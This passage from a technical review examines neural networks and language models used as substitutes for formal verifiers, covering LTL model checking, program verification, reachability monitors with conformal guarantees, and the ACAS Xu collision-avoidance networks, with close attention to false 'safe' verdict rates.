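Suppose the door of a stationary train has three states: idle, waiting (a passenger has pressed the button) and open. An idle door can stay idle or start waiting, a waiting door can keep waiting or open, and an open door becomes idle again. The proposition "request" is true in the waiting state, and "grant" is true in the open state.

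No finite test can show that this door breaks the rule, because a door that has stayed shut for an hour may still open. The violation is an infinite run, which a model checker writes as a lasso, a beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. Here the lasso is "idle, then waiting forever".

To find a run that violates the property, the checker negates the property, which gives "at some point there is a request, and no grant ever follows". It turns this into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an infinite run and accepts the run if the machine can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. Two states are enough here, "watching" and the accepting state, "unanswered". The automaton starts in "watching", may move to "unanswered" at any request, and can stay there only while no grant arrives.

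The checker then pairs every door state with every automaton state, which gives six pairs, and follows only the moves that both machines allow. The pair (waiting, unanswered) leads back to itself, so the door can violate the property. If an engineer deletes the transition from waiting to itself, the loop disappears, the door must open after every request, and the verdict changes to "satisfies".

This set of pairs, called the product, is the combined automaton whose size makes model checking slow. A system of ten components with ten states each can have 10^10 states. The formula's automaton can double in size with every symbol, so a system with 1,000 states and a formula with 20 symbols could produce about a billion pairs. Model checkers use many tricks to avoid building all of them, but the worst case remains. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete and therefore at least as hard as SAT, so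 the limits on SAT networks apply here too.

### OCTAL replaces the product with a sum

Attempts to learn a model checker's verdict predate the graph networks now used for the task. *Approximate LTL model checking* (2018) tried boosted decision trees and compared them with the model checker NuSMV. *A GNN Based Approach to LTL Model Checking* (2021) criticises an earlier method of this kind for needing a separate dataset for every length of formula and model.

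Mukherjee and colleagues designed OCTAL to accept formulas and systems of any length without building the product. It joins the two in one graph:

- Every state and every transition of the system becomes a node, with edges between a transition and the states it connects.
- The formula becomes a tree, with operators at the branches and variables at the leaves.
- Each leaf is linked to every transition whose label contains the same variable.

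The graph's size depends on the sum of the sizes of the system and the formula, not on their product. A graph neural network passes messages for three rounds, averages all the node vectors, and classifies the graph as "satisfies" or "violates".

In only three rounds, a message travels little more than one transition along the system, because getting from one state to the next takes two edges. It can take shortcuts through the formula's leaves, but unlike the exact checker, the network almost certainly can't follow a run around a loop of dozens of states. It has to rely on other regularities in the graph.

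The 2023 version of the work tests general model checking on two datasets. SynthGen is built from random formulas, and RERSGen from the specifications of RERS, a model-checking competition. OCTAL was trained on SynthGen for both tests. Precision is the share of "satisfies" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of satisfying systems the network recognises. Because half the systems in each dataset violate their formula, the false-safe rate can be calculated from precision and recall.

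| | SynthGen | RERSGen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| Precision | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| Recall | 67.5% | 89.4% |
| "Satisfies" verdicts that are wrong | about 15 in 100 | about 10 in 100 |
| False-safe rate | about 12% | about 10% |

The better result comes from an easier test set, since RERSGen systems have at most 21 states and the training systems had up to 95. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained on RERSGen and tested on the larger SynthGen systems. Accuracy was 75.3%, precision 86.0% and recall 60.6%, which puts the false-safe rate at about 10%. The larger systems therefore led to more false alarms but no more false "safe" verdicts. This is better than the result for the SAT networks, whose false-safe rates rose steeply with size, though 95 states is still tiny for a model checker.

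### What the labels measure

The "systems" in these tests are automata, not programs or circuits. Mukherjee and colleagues generated them from LTL formulas with a translation tool, LTL3BA. They also took 900 specifications from the RERS competition and built automata from those, instead of using the competition's own systems.

Each specification was paired with four automata. Two violate it, and one is equivalent to it, meaning that it permits exactly the same runs. The last satisfies it strictly, by permitting only some of those runs. Nearly every real system that meets a specification is of this last kind. For example, a door that opens on every request also has a fixed opening speed, a warning chime and many other features not covered by the specification.

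Mukherjee and colleagues examined the satisfying systems that OCTAL wrongly rejected in SynthGen and found that all of them were strict cases. If strict cases make up half of the satisfying systems in the test set, as they do in the construction, a recall of 67.5% means that OCTAL correctly classified every equivalent system but only about 35% of the strict ones. If an engineer had only strict cases and violations, in equal numbers, and the false-safe rate stayed at 12%, about 25% of "satisfies" verdicts would be wrong, instead of 15%.

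The first version of the paper, from 2022, reports much higher accuracies, including 96.6% on a set with the same range of sizes as SynthGen, but it seems to have tested only equivalence. In one experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues deleted transitions from satisfying systems and labelled the results as violations. But deleting a transition can only remove runs, so a system that satisfied an LTL formula still satisfies it. In the train door example, deleting a transition repaired the fault. The labels make sense only if the test is whether the system permits every run that the formula permits. When the 2023 version tested equivalence separately, accuracy was again about 95%.

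This also weakens the paper's most ambitious test on larger automata, in which a network trained on automata with up to 95 states was right 84.2% of the time on a set with automata of up to 2,234 states. That is respectable for matching a formula to its own automaton, but it is little evidence that the network can find a violation in a large system.

In the deletion experiment, OCTAL could tell the damaged automaton from the original 83.6% of the time when 30% of the transitions were removed. Mukherjee and colleagues say that below 30%, the two graphs overlap so much that the network's internal vectors for them become similar. They call such cases uncommon in practice because different software implementations usually differ more. But such cases are routine in verification, because an engineer who fixes a bug and reruns the check often has two systems that differ in a single transition.

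### How much time OCTAL saves

On SynthGen, the network itself is 351 times as fast as LTL3BA and 52 times as fast as Spot, another exact tool. But building the joined graph, which has to happen first, takes far longer than running the network.

| Time for the SynthGen test | Seconds |
|---|---|
| LTL3BA | 1,154 |
| Spot | 171 |
| OCTAL, network only | 3.3 |
| OCTAL, with graph construction | 104 |

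When construction time is included, OCTAL's speed-up falls to 11 times over LTL3BA and 1.7 times over Spot. On RERSGen, it is 2 times over LTL3BA and 1.6 times over Spot. The abstract's "up to 11×" therefore compares OCTAL with LTL3BA, the slower of the two exact tools. OCTAL takes about 67 seconds less than Spot over the whole test, but it gets 22% of the verdicts wrong.

Mukherjee and colleagues had not optimised the graph construction and expected to speed it up considerably. However, the comparison also favoured the network in one respect, because the exact tools received each system as a formula and had to translate it before checking. A model checker given a ready-made automaton would not need this step.

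LTL3BA can process every specification in SynthGen within two minutes, so the test leaves out the cases where exact checking fails. The 2022 version included specifications on which LTL3BA timed out, and OCTAL was about five times as fast overall in that version.

### Predicting a run instead of a verdict

In *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer to take an LTL formula and generate a run that satisfies it, written as a lasso. If the formula describes a system together with the negation of its safety property, such a run violates that property.

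The training formulas combined patterns that are common in practice, and Spot supplied one satisfying run for each. This process generated about 1.66 million examples in 24 hours on 20 processors. On new formulas of the same kind, 96.8% of the transformer's runs were correct, but only 69.1% matched Spot's. In more than a quarter of cases, the network found a valid run that differed from Spot's.

The transformer also did well on longer formulas. Hahn and colleagues collected 5,704 formulas for which Spot had failed to find a run within 60 seconds, some of them twice as long as any in training. The transformer wrote a correct run for 83% of them, taking 15 seconds on average on one processor. Some of the others may have no satisfying run, so its success rate on the solvable formulas could be higher. In a separate test on random formulas, a network trained on sizes up to 35 was right on 92.2%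 of larger ones, up to size 50. Accuracy dropped significantly when the network received only each symbol's position in the text, rather than its position in the formula's tree.

These successes are more convincing than OCTAL's because a simple program can check each run without trusting the network. The program follows the beginning of the lasso and its loop, working out which parts of the formula hold at each point. For the door, it would confirm that each step is a permitted transition and that the loop contains a request but no grant. The 4,700 or so runs that Spot missed are correct regardless of how reliable the network is.

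Changing the kind of formula hurt performance far more than changing its length. A network trained on random formulas solved 24.7% of the practical patterns, and one trained on the patterns solved 38.5% of the random formulas. Almost none of these answers matched Spot's, which Hahn and colleagues take as evidence that the networks had learned the logic rather than how to imitate the tool. But failing on most formulas of an unfamiliar kind is hard to reconcile with having learned the logic. Every model also failed on a short handmade formula in which "a" must hold until each of four conflicting combinations of "b" and "c" has appeared.

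A run can confirm a violation but not a "safe" verdict, just as a satisfying assignment in SAT can confirm that a formula is satisfiable but not that it is unsatisfiable. Hahn and colleagues trained only on satisfiable formulas, and their transformer always tries to produce a run. If the run is wrong, either there is no violation or the network missed one. Treating every wrong run as "safe" would give a false-safe rate of about 3% on formulas like those in training, and about 75% when a network trained on random formulas is tested on the practical patterns.

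Later networks also leave some verdicts unsupported. *Learning to Check LTL Satisfiability and to Generate Traces via Differentiable Trace Checking* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that gives both a verdict and a run. On large datasets, it was on average 186 times as fast as the exact tool nuXmv. However, a run can support only the answer "satisfiable". *ITG* reports that neural run generators fail as formulas grow, and instead uses a language model to propose runs to an exact checker, repeatedly if necessary. The remaining verdicts need a proof, which in *Neural Model Checking* (2024) is itself a neural network that an exact solver checks.

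### Language models as program verifiers

Language models can answer questions about temporal logic without any special training. *LTLBench* (Tang and Belle, 2024) tested six models on 2,000 small problems with three events each, labelled by NuSMV. The best model scored 60%, and the accuracy of all six fell towards chance as the formulas gained operators. Those models are long obsolete, and some of the labels may be wrong. In the paper's sample program, event 1 can lead to event 2 or event 3, written as two separate lines of a "case" statement. NuSMV applies only the first line whose condition holds, so it checks a system with fewer runs than the one described to the language models.

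The 2026 results are far better and cover real programming languages. They use tasks from SV-COMP, an annual competition for program verifiers. The competition deducts 32 points for a false "safe" verdict, 16 for a false alarm and nothing for "unknown".

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if 2,328 C programs always terminate. Termination is a temporal property ("the program eventually stops"), and no algorithm can decide it for every program, so exact tools cannot always give an answer. Each model answered ten times per program, and any disagreement counted as "unknown". Scored this way, GPT-5 got 3,520 points, between the competition's winner, PROTON (3,685), and the runner-up, UAutomizer (3,334). With a single answer per program, it got 3,211. PROTON isn't strictly sound, because it uses what Sultan and colleagues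 call "high-confidence" checks when it cannot find an infinite loop.

When a model answered that a program might run forever, it also had to describe the loop in a form that UAutomizer could confirm. GPT-5 gave a valid description with only 41% of its correct answers that a program might run forever. An answer of "terminates" needed no evidence, so a false one would have gone unnoticed outside a benchmark. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly said would terminate averaged about 13,500 tokens, three times the length of those it correctly said would terminate.

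SV-COMP's tasks are public, so models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, partly because renaming functions and variables made no difference. They leave tests on large working codebases to future work.

Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, studied memory errors, leaks and integer overflows in C programs. In their system, a language model summarises each function in English, starting with functions that call no others, so that it can judge a function without rereading all the code that function calls. The table totals their results for two language models and two conventional verifiers on 1,266 unsafe programs and 1,520 safe ones.

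| | Unsafe programs called safe | Safe programs called unsafe | Safe programs recognised | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 354 | 1,166 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 165 | 230 | 1,290 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 0 | 0 | 1,365 | 247 |
| Symbiotic | 2 | 0 | 1,263 | 301 |

One sentence in the paper defines a "positive" as a program that satisfies the property, which would swap false positives and false negatives. The scoring and discussion only make sense if a positive is a program that violates the property, so the table uses that definition.

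Sonnet's false-safe rate of 0.3% is by far the lowest of any network described so far, and newer models may well do better. GPT-5.4's rate was 13% on the same programs with the same method, so an engineer can't assume that a strong model will have a low rate. Sonnet's result is also less useful than it looks, because CPAchecker made no errors and still recognised about 200 more safe programs. The language models have the advantage of always answering, while CPAchecker gave no verdict in 247 cases. All but one of those cases involve data structures such as linked lists, and that category also contains all four of Sonnet's missed bugs and 251 of its 354 false alarms.

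Neither study trained a model on a verifier's labels. According to Sultan and colleagues, Alon and David did so for termination in 2022, using graph networks and labeling programs that timed out as non-terminating. Such labels train the network to reject programs that are merely slow, which causes false alarms but does not compromise soundness.

Recent work on hardware mostly uses learning to speed up an exact model checker, which still gives the verdict. *AutoPDR* (2026) predicts which checker settings will suit a circuit, and *LeGend* (2026) proposes lemmas, the intermediate facts from which the checker builds its proof.

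## Reachability classifiers and their statistical guarantees

The networks described so far had to make predictions about formulas, automata or programs they had never seen. A surrogate's task is much easier if the system and the safety property stay fixed and only the starting state varies. For example, the state of a pendulum balancing upright on a moving cart is two numbers, its angle and its angular speed. A network that predicts whether the pendulum will tip over only has to learn which combinations of angle and speed lead to a fall.

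The time-bounded reachability question is whether a system can get from its current state to an unsafe one within a given time. Engineers ask this about hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches, as a heater controlled by a thermostat does. No algorithm can answer the question for every hybrid system, so the exact tools sometimes return "unknown", and they are often too slow to use while the system is running. A neural network that answers in a millisecond could warn a controller in time to act.

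### A pendulum, a neuron and a quadcopter

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017), in *How to Learn a Model Checker*, trained such networks for three standard examples. The pendulum has to stay within 45 degrees of vertical. A model of a spiking neuron has to keep its voltage above a lower limit, and a quadcopter described by seven variables has to stay off the ground. (They called the method neural model checking, but it differs from the 2024 method of the same name.)

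To label a state, they simulated the system from that state and recorded whether it became unsafe within the time limit. All three systems are deterministic, so one simulation per state is enough. The simulation only covers discrete moments, so a label could be wrong if a violation begins and ends between two of them.

The networks were tiny, with at most three hidden layers of ten neurons each. Training on 20,000 states took between 2 and 19 seconds, and each verdict took about a millisecond. On new states, the best classifier for each system was 99.82% to 100% accurate.

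These scores are far higher than NeuroSAT's 85%, and much of the difference comes from the task. Two nearby states of a pendulum usually evolve in nearly the same way, while changing one literal in a formula can change whether it is satisfiable.

Phan and colleagues report a "false negative rate", which is the number of false "safe" verdicts divided by the number of all states tested, not just the unsafe ones. The table shows this converted into a false-safe rate for three of the networks, each tested on 10,000 states.

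| | Pendulum (ReLU network) | Neuron (sigmoid network) | Quadcopter (sigmoid network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "safe" verdicts, share of all states | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| Unsafe states in the test | 12.5% | 54.7% | 72.2% |
| False-safe rate | 0.56% | 0.16% | 0.10% |
| "Safe" verdicts that are wrong | 0.08% | 0.20% | 0.25% |

The pendulum and quadcopter networks have the same published rate, but the pendulum network misses unsafe states nearly six times as often. Even so, 0.56% is a very low false-safe rate compared with those of the SAT networks.

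### Errors at the boundary

Phan and colleagues found that the errors cluster along the boundary between safe and unsafe states. They divided the maps for the pendulum and the neuron into 400 cells and tested 10,000 states in each. Most cells had no errors. In the worst cells, the 99% confidence intervals for false "safe" verdicts reached 1.9% of states for the pendulum and 3.8% for the neuron, although the average over each whole map was under 0.2%.

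A system heading for an accident normally has to cross this boundary. Suppose the time limit is five seconds and the pendulum will fall in eight. Its present state counts as safe, because the fall is more than five seconds away, but in three seconds it will count as unsafe. The monitor should raise the alarm when the system crosses the boundary, which is where the network is least reliable.

This may be less serious than it sounds. If the band of errors is thin, a monitor that checks many times a second will warn slightly late instead of missing the danger. Whether a late warning is good enough depends on how long the controller needs to recover, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

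### What a test without errors proves

For the pendulum, a group of five networks voting together made no errors on 10,000 states. Phan and colleagues give each measured rate a 99% confidence interval, using a method due to Wilson. When n tests produce no errors, the upper end of the interval is

z² / (n + z²),

where z is about 2.576 for 99% confidence. For 10,000 tests this is about 0.066%.

A monitor that answers one query a second answers 86,400 a day. If its queries resemble the tested states, an error rate of 0.066% means 57 false "safe" verdicts a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 57. Clopper and Pearson's method, which the same group adopted in 2018, reduces this upper limit to about 46 a day. Under Wilson's method, reducing it to one error a year would take about 210 million tests with no errors.

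Unlike a PAC guarantee, this kind of bound does not depend on the network's size or how it was trained, but it requires test states that were not used to train or choose the network.

It also requires the queries to resemble the test states, which Phan and colleagues drew evenly from the whole map. A working system visits some states much more than others. A follow-up paper, *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018), tested networks on states that simulated runs visit, after adding such states to the training data. Accuracy rose from 96.68% to 100% for a car's powertrain, but fell from 99.95% to 99.14% for a cruise controller.

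Both papers also use a sequential test, which stops as soon as it has enough evidence to decide whether a network meets a target. To certify that false "safe" verdicts make up at most 0.2% of all states, the test compares a rate of 0.1% with a rate of 0.3%. Each false "safe" verdict makes the higher rate three times as likely relative to the lower one, and every other result makes it slightly less likely. With a 1% chance of a wrong decision in either direction, a network that gives no false "safe" verdicts passes after about 2,300 states, and each false "safe" verdict adds about 550.

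The certificate is weaker than its wording suggests. A network that gives false "safe" verdicts on 0.3% or more of queries has at most a 1% chance of passing the test, but this limit does not apply to rates between 0.2% and 0.3%. At one query a second, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 260 false "safe" verdicts a day.

### Exchanging missed dangers for false alarms

Adjusting the threshold, which did not help with NeuroSAT, works better here. Phan and colleagues lowered the score at which the quadcopter network calls a state unsafe from 0.5 to 0.05, which eliminated every false "safe" verdict on the test set and reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. But they chose the threshold by looking at the test results, so a valid confidence interval would need a new set of states.

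They also retrained the networks on their own mistakes. For the neuron, over nine rounds of retraining, they collected 31 unsafe states that the network had misclassified as safe. On 10,000 fresh states, false "safe" verdicts fell from 13 to 0, while false alarms rose from 9 to 71. This is a good trade if false alarms do little harm, but the confidence interval for the retrained network's rate of false "safe" verdicts still extends up to 0.066%.

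The 2018 paper covers six systems and uses a more active method, in which a search program looks for states that the network wrongly classifies as safe and adds them to the training data. For the neuron, the quadcopter and a helicopter, the search soon found no more errors. For the powertrain, the search was still finding about 70 per round. After 150 rounds, false "safe" verdicts had fallen only from 0.33% to 0.15% of all states, while false alarms had risen from 0.48% to 2.89%.

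Phan and colleagues prove that this procedure eventually removes every false "safe" verdict with high probability. The proof assumes that the search always finds an error if one exists. Such a search could check the network's "safe" verdicts exactly by itself, so the network would add only speed.

The follow-up also shows that these networks become less accurate as more of the system's constants vary. When one constant in the neuron model could vary by up to 50% in either direction, the network was still right 99.8% of the time. With five varying constants and the same amount of training data, accuracy fell to 97.8%, and false "safe" verdicts rose from 0.2% to 1.5% of all states. An engineer who wants one network for a range of slightly different pendulums therefore gives up some accuracy.

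### Conformal prediction step by step

A confidence interval describes a network's overall performance, but a controller needs a measure of reliability for the verdict on the current state. In 2019, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues introduced neural predictive monitoring to address this. It combines a reachability classifier with conformal prediction, a statistical method that can return more than one label when the prediction is uncertain.

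Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, set out the procedure:

1. Set aside some labelled states, called the calibration set, and train the network on the others.
2. Give each calibration state a strangeness score, equal to one minus the probability that the network assigns to the true label. The score is high when the network is confident and wrong.
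3. For a new state, compute the score that each label would have if it were the true one.
4. For each label, find the proportion of calibration states that are at least as strange. This is the label's p-value.
5. Keep every label whose p-value is above a chosen error level ε.

Suppose there are 999 calibration states, and the network says that a new state is safe with 97% probability. The score is 0.03 for "safe" and 0.97 for "unsafe". If 199 calibration states score above 0.03 and 4 score above 0.97, the new state is added to each count, so the p-values are about 0.2 for "safe" and 0.005 for "unsafe". At an error level of 5%, only "safe" remains, but at 0.1% both labels remain and the monitor has no definite answer.

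The method's guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new state comes from the same source as the calibration states, its true score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It has a 5% chance of being among the 50 strangest, and the procedure discards the true label only in that case. The procedure therefore keeps the true label 95% of the time, however poor the network is, though a poor network produces more answers with two labels.

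The formal condition is called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the states is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it.

### Rejecting doubtful predictions

The p-values also help identify the monitor's likely mistakes. A prediction's credibility is the p-value of the predicted label, and its confidence is one minus the p-value of the other label. In the example above, credibility is 20% and confidence is 99.5%. Low credibility means the state looks unlike the calibration data, and low confidence means the other label is also plausible.

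A second, very simple classifier learns from these two numbers which predictions tend to be wrong, and the monitor rejects those. After a rejection, a system could switch to a slower but safer controller.

*Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) tested this on six systems under realistic conditions, where the monitor receives only noisy and incomplete measurements. For the pendulum, it receives a noisy reading of the energy instead of the angle and speed. The better of the paper's two designs estimates the true state, then classifies it. The table gives that design's results for five of the systems, each tested on 10,000 cases.

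| System | Accuracy | False "safe" verdicts | False "safe" verdicts not rejected | Predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 98.42% | 91 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Coupled oscillators | 99.68% | 17 | 0 | 3.5% |
| Three water tanks | 98.93% | 56 | 4 | 10.5% |
| Enzyme reactions | 99.24% | 52 | 0 | 6.1% |
| Helicopter | 99.84% | 8 | 0 | 4.0% |

The rejection rule catches most of the dangerous errors, and all of them for three systems, which is a real improvement over a verdict alone. However, most of the rejected predictions were correct. For the pendulum, the monitor rejected about 1,000 predictions to catch 144 errors of both kinds. It still missed ten false "safe" verdicts, a rate that would produce about 86 a day at one query a second.

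Cairoli and colleagues then retrained the networks on cases like those they had rejected. For the pendulum, the number of undetected false "safe" verdicts fell from ten to six, and the share of rejected predictions fell to 7.7%.

The rejection rule is itself learned, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee concerns how often the set of labels contains the true one, while the number of errors the rule fails to reject is only measured on test data.

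### What 95% coverage leaves out

A 95% coverage guarantee is an average over all states, so the errors can fall unevenly between safe and unsafe ones. Only 12.5% of states in the 2017 pendulum test were unsafe. If all the errors fell on those states, a monitor with 95% coverage could discard the correct label for 40% of them.

As a remedy, the 2023 tutorial describes calculating each label's p-value using only calibration states that have that label. The procedure then discards "unsafe" for at most a share ε of the unsafe states. If the controller treats a state as safe only when "safe" is the sole remaining label, the false-safe rate is at most ε. Of the guarantees for learned monitors discussed here, this one is closest to what an engineer wants to know.

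A small ε still requires a lot of data. With n unsafe states in the calibration set, the p-value for "unsafe" can hardly go below 1/(n + 1). A false-safe rate of one in a million therefore requires about a million such states, since with fewer the monitor would almost never rule out "unsafe".

Even this version doesn't give a guarantee for each state. A monitor could be right about every unsafe state far from the boundary and wrong about most of those close to it, and still meet its target on average.

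The guarantees also assume exchangeable data, but a monitor tracks one system over time, and each state depends on the one before. Cairoli and colleagues tested the effect of this by taking overlapping stretches from long simulated runs. Coverage stayed close to 95%, although the theory no longer guaranteed it, but the monitors became less useful. For the pendulum, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 91.5%, and the share of predictions rejected rose from 10% to 31%. For the neuron, the rejection rule caught only 82% of the errors, and about 1.7% of all predictions were wrong but not rejected.

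Retraining on rejected cases also breaks the condition, because the calibration set then contains more difficult states than the system will normally meet. In the experiments this increased coverage to about 97% or more, so breaking the condition did no visible harm there.

When Cairoli and colleagues increased the measurement noise in the water tanks, both accuracy and error detection fell. The share of rejected predictions rose, and they suggest using such a rise as a warning that something has changed.

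Many real systems are also random, so the same starting state can lead to either a safe or an unsafe future. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) predicts a range for the margin by which the system will meet its requirement, with negative values for violations. If the whole range is above zero, the system will probably stay safe, and if the range includes zero, the outcome is uncertain. The paper states its goal as a guarantee for each starting state, but its conformal method ensures coverage only on average over states.

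### Learned reachable sets

The classifiers above apply to a given controller. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability addresses the harder problem of finding the states from which an accident is unavoidable even with the best possible control. These states form the backward reachable tube, and a vehicle that stays outside it can always avoid a collision.

The exact method assigns each state a value, which is the smallest safety margin the system will reach if steered as well as possible. A value of zero or below means an accident is unavoidable. Computing the values requires solving a differential equation on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions. A system of three cars, each described by two coordinates and a heading, has nine dimensions, so a grid with 100 points along each dimension would have 10^18 points.

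DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) replaces the grid with a neural network. The network is trained to reduce its error in satisfying the differential equation, so it needs no labels from an exact solution. The method is fast enough for large systems, but the network may give a positive value to a state that leads to a crash.

Lin and Bansal (2023) describe their earlier method for correcting this in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. The method finds the highest value the network assigns to any state from which its own controller crashes, then accepts only states with higher values. If the search covered every state, every accepted state would be provably safe. In practice the method checks only random samples, and a single badly misjudged state can make it discard a large region that is mostly safe.

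Their newer method tolerates some errors and counts them. It draws N random states from the region that the network calls safe, simulates each one, and counts the number k that crash. The unsafe share of the region is then at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β.

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer crashes if the true share were exactly ε. In the three-car example, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states, or about 0.02%, led to a crash. From this, Lin and Bansal conclude with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region is safe. They also prove that conformal prediction leads to the same formula.

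Because all the samples come from the region called safe, this bounds the share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong, not the false-safe rate.

Lin and Bansal increased the volume of the certified region by almost half by tolerating more errors, accepting 99.974% safety instead of 99.999%. They also retrained the network on simulated outcomes, weighting errors that make a state look too safe 1,000 times as heavily as errors in the other direction. At a required safety level of 99.99%, retraining enlarged the region by 2.3% for the cars and 9.6% for a landing rocket. For a rocket that also had to avoid forbidden zones, only the retrained network had a region that met the requirement, and that region was sizeable.

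The simulations assume that the vehicle model is accurate and that nothing disturbs the vehicle. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis can account for worst-case disturbances, such as gusts of wind, but Lin and Bansal have left these for future work in their sampling method. *From Global to Local* (2026) continues this research with hierarchical probabilistic verification for learned reachability.

### Guarantees that allow for distribution shift

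Simulated cars and pendulums never behave exactly like real ones. If engineers know how much more or less likely each calibration state will become, they can correct for the change in the mix of states by giving more weight to those that will become more common. The 2023 tutorial describes this method.

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume only that the real system's behaviour stays within a certain statistical distance of the simulator's. They widen the prediction intervals enough to cover every possibility within that distance. They apply the method to simulated drone swarms, where one drone that ignores the agreed plan can shift the behaviour of the whole group.

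This supports a strong safety claim only if the distance is very small. Total variation distance, one of the allowed measures, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the test data limit false "safe" verdicts to 0.066% of queries and the real system is at a distance of 1%, the limit rises to 1.066%. At one query a second, that means up to about 920 false "safe" verdicts a day instead of 57.

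Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the distance is often not known exactly in advance, and treat it as a setting that engineers can raise to be more cautious. The guarantee holds if the chosen distance is large enough, but simulator data can't show whether it is.

### Are these error rates low enough?

Phan and colleagues consider their networks' accuracy "acceptable in many practical applications". They argue that errors are already rare, that tuning and retraining can make them rarer, and that a few thousand simulations are enough to certify the result. An exact tool may also be too slow to warn of a danger in time, in which case an imperfect warning is the only one available.

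That last argument is weakest for the systems in their own paper. They labeled each state by running one simulation, and a monitor could often do the same while the system is operating. Cairoli and colleagues note that checking a model at runtime generally takes a lot of computation "unless the model is fully deterministic", and all three of the 2017 systems are deterministic. A network saves much more time when the system is random, because an exact answer might then require thousands of simulations per query.

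The 2018 paper makes a narrower claim about monitoring, recommending the networks for runtime uses where a low probability of false "safe" verdicts is acceptable. Its example is performance monitoring, where a missed warning might lead to a slow response instead of a crash.

How much a missed warning matters depends on what else protects the system. If engineers have already verified the main controller, a learned monitor is an extra precaution, and a missed warning leaves the system no worse off than it would be without the monitor. In the Simplex architecture, by contrast, the main controller is unverified, and the system relies on a monitor to switch to a safe backup in time. Cairoli and colleagues suggest their method for this role because, in theory, a designer can make the probability of failing to switch arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough ε. But a smaller ε leaves more states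 with both labels, so the system will switch to its backup more often, and the guaranteed probability is still an average over states like those in the calibration set.

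## An aviation case: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables compressed into networks

The best-documented attempt to replace an exactly computed safety component with neural networks involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed its decisions in advance and stored them in a table, but the table was too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and others have analysed those networks with exact tools ever since.

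The table recommends manoeuvres but proves nothing, so it is not a formal verifier. An aircraft that follows it can still collide, and even a perfect copy would only be as safe as the table. But the copying problem is much the same, because the table gives a reference answer for every state it lists and one kind of error is far worse than the other. Outputting "clear of conflict" where the table lists a turn is equivalent to a false "safe" verdict from a verifier. The task is easier than copying a SAT solver in one respect, because the table is finite and researchers can train and test the network on all of it.

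### What the table contains

Once a second, the system takes in seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, or strong right turn.

The table holds a score for each advisory in each state. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule that computes such scores, a form of dynamic programming:

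Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s. R is the immediate reward, which is negative for collisions and for unnecessary alerts, and T is the probability that state s′ comes next. The maximum is the best score available from that next state, and γ discounts future rewards. Repeating the update carries the penalty for a collision back to the states that lead to one. Because the score balances a small chance of collision against the nuisance of an alert, the best-scoring advisory may leave some risk of collision.

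Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the ACAS Xu table has 120 million states and 600 million scores. It takes up over 2 GB, even after the designers reduced it by a factor of 180. Older certified aircraft computers would need a version under about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

The wider ACAS X family is already in use. According to Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, the US Federal Aviation Administration has approved it. The compressed networks, however, are research prototypes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) still treats certification of such networks as a future step.

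### Training networks to imitate it

Julian and colleagues first trained a network to minimise the squared error in the scores. The scores were accurate, but the network's advisory often differed from the table's, because the best two advisories in a state may have nearly equal scores. They then increased the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other too high, since these errors could change the decision. In states where the table's advisory is a turn, the network then gave the same advisory 90–94% of the time, up from 72–74%.

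A single network with about 600,000 weights disagreed with the table in 2.02% of states. It needed 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's memory, but took 50 times as long as the table to give an answer. Julian and colleagues therefore split the job among 45 networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Only one small network runs at a time, so getting an answer is slightly faster than with the table.

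Julian and colleagues tested the 45 networks in 10 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.47 in 10,000 with the table and 1.85 in 10,000 with the first set of networks, about 25% higher, although maps of the networks' advisories looked much like the table's. Part of the increase came from an abrupt jump in the table's scores, which the networks smoothed out. After the researchers removed the jump from the training data and accounted for adjustments the system makes to the scores in flight, the probability fell to 1.45 in 10,000, about the same as with the table.

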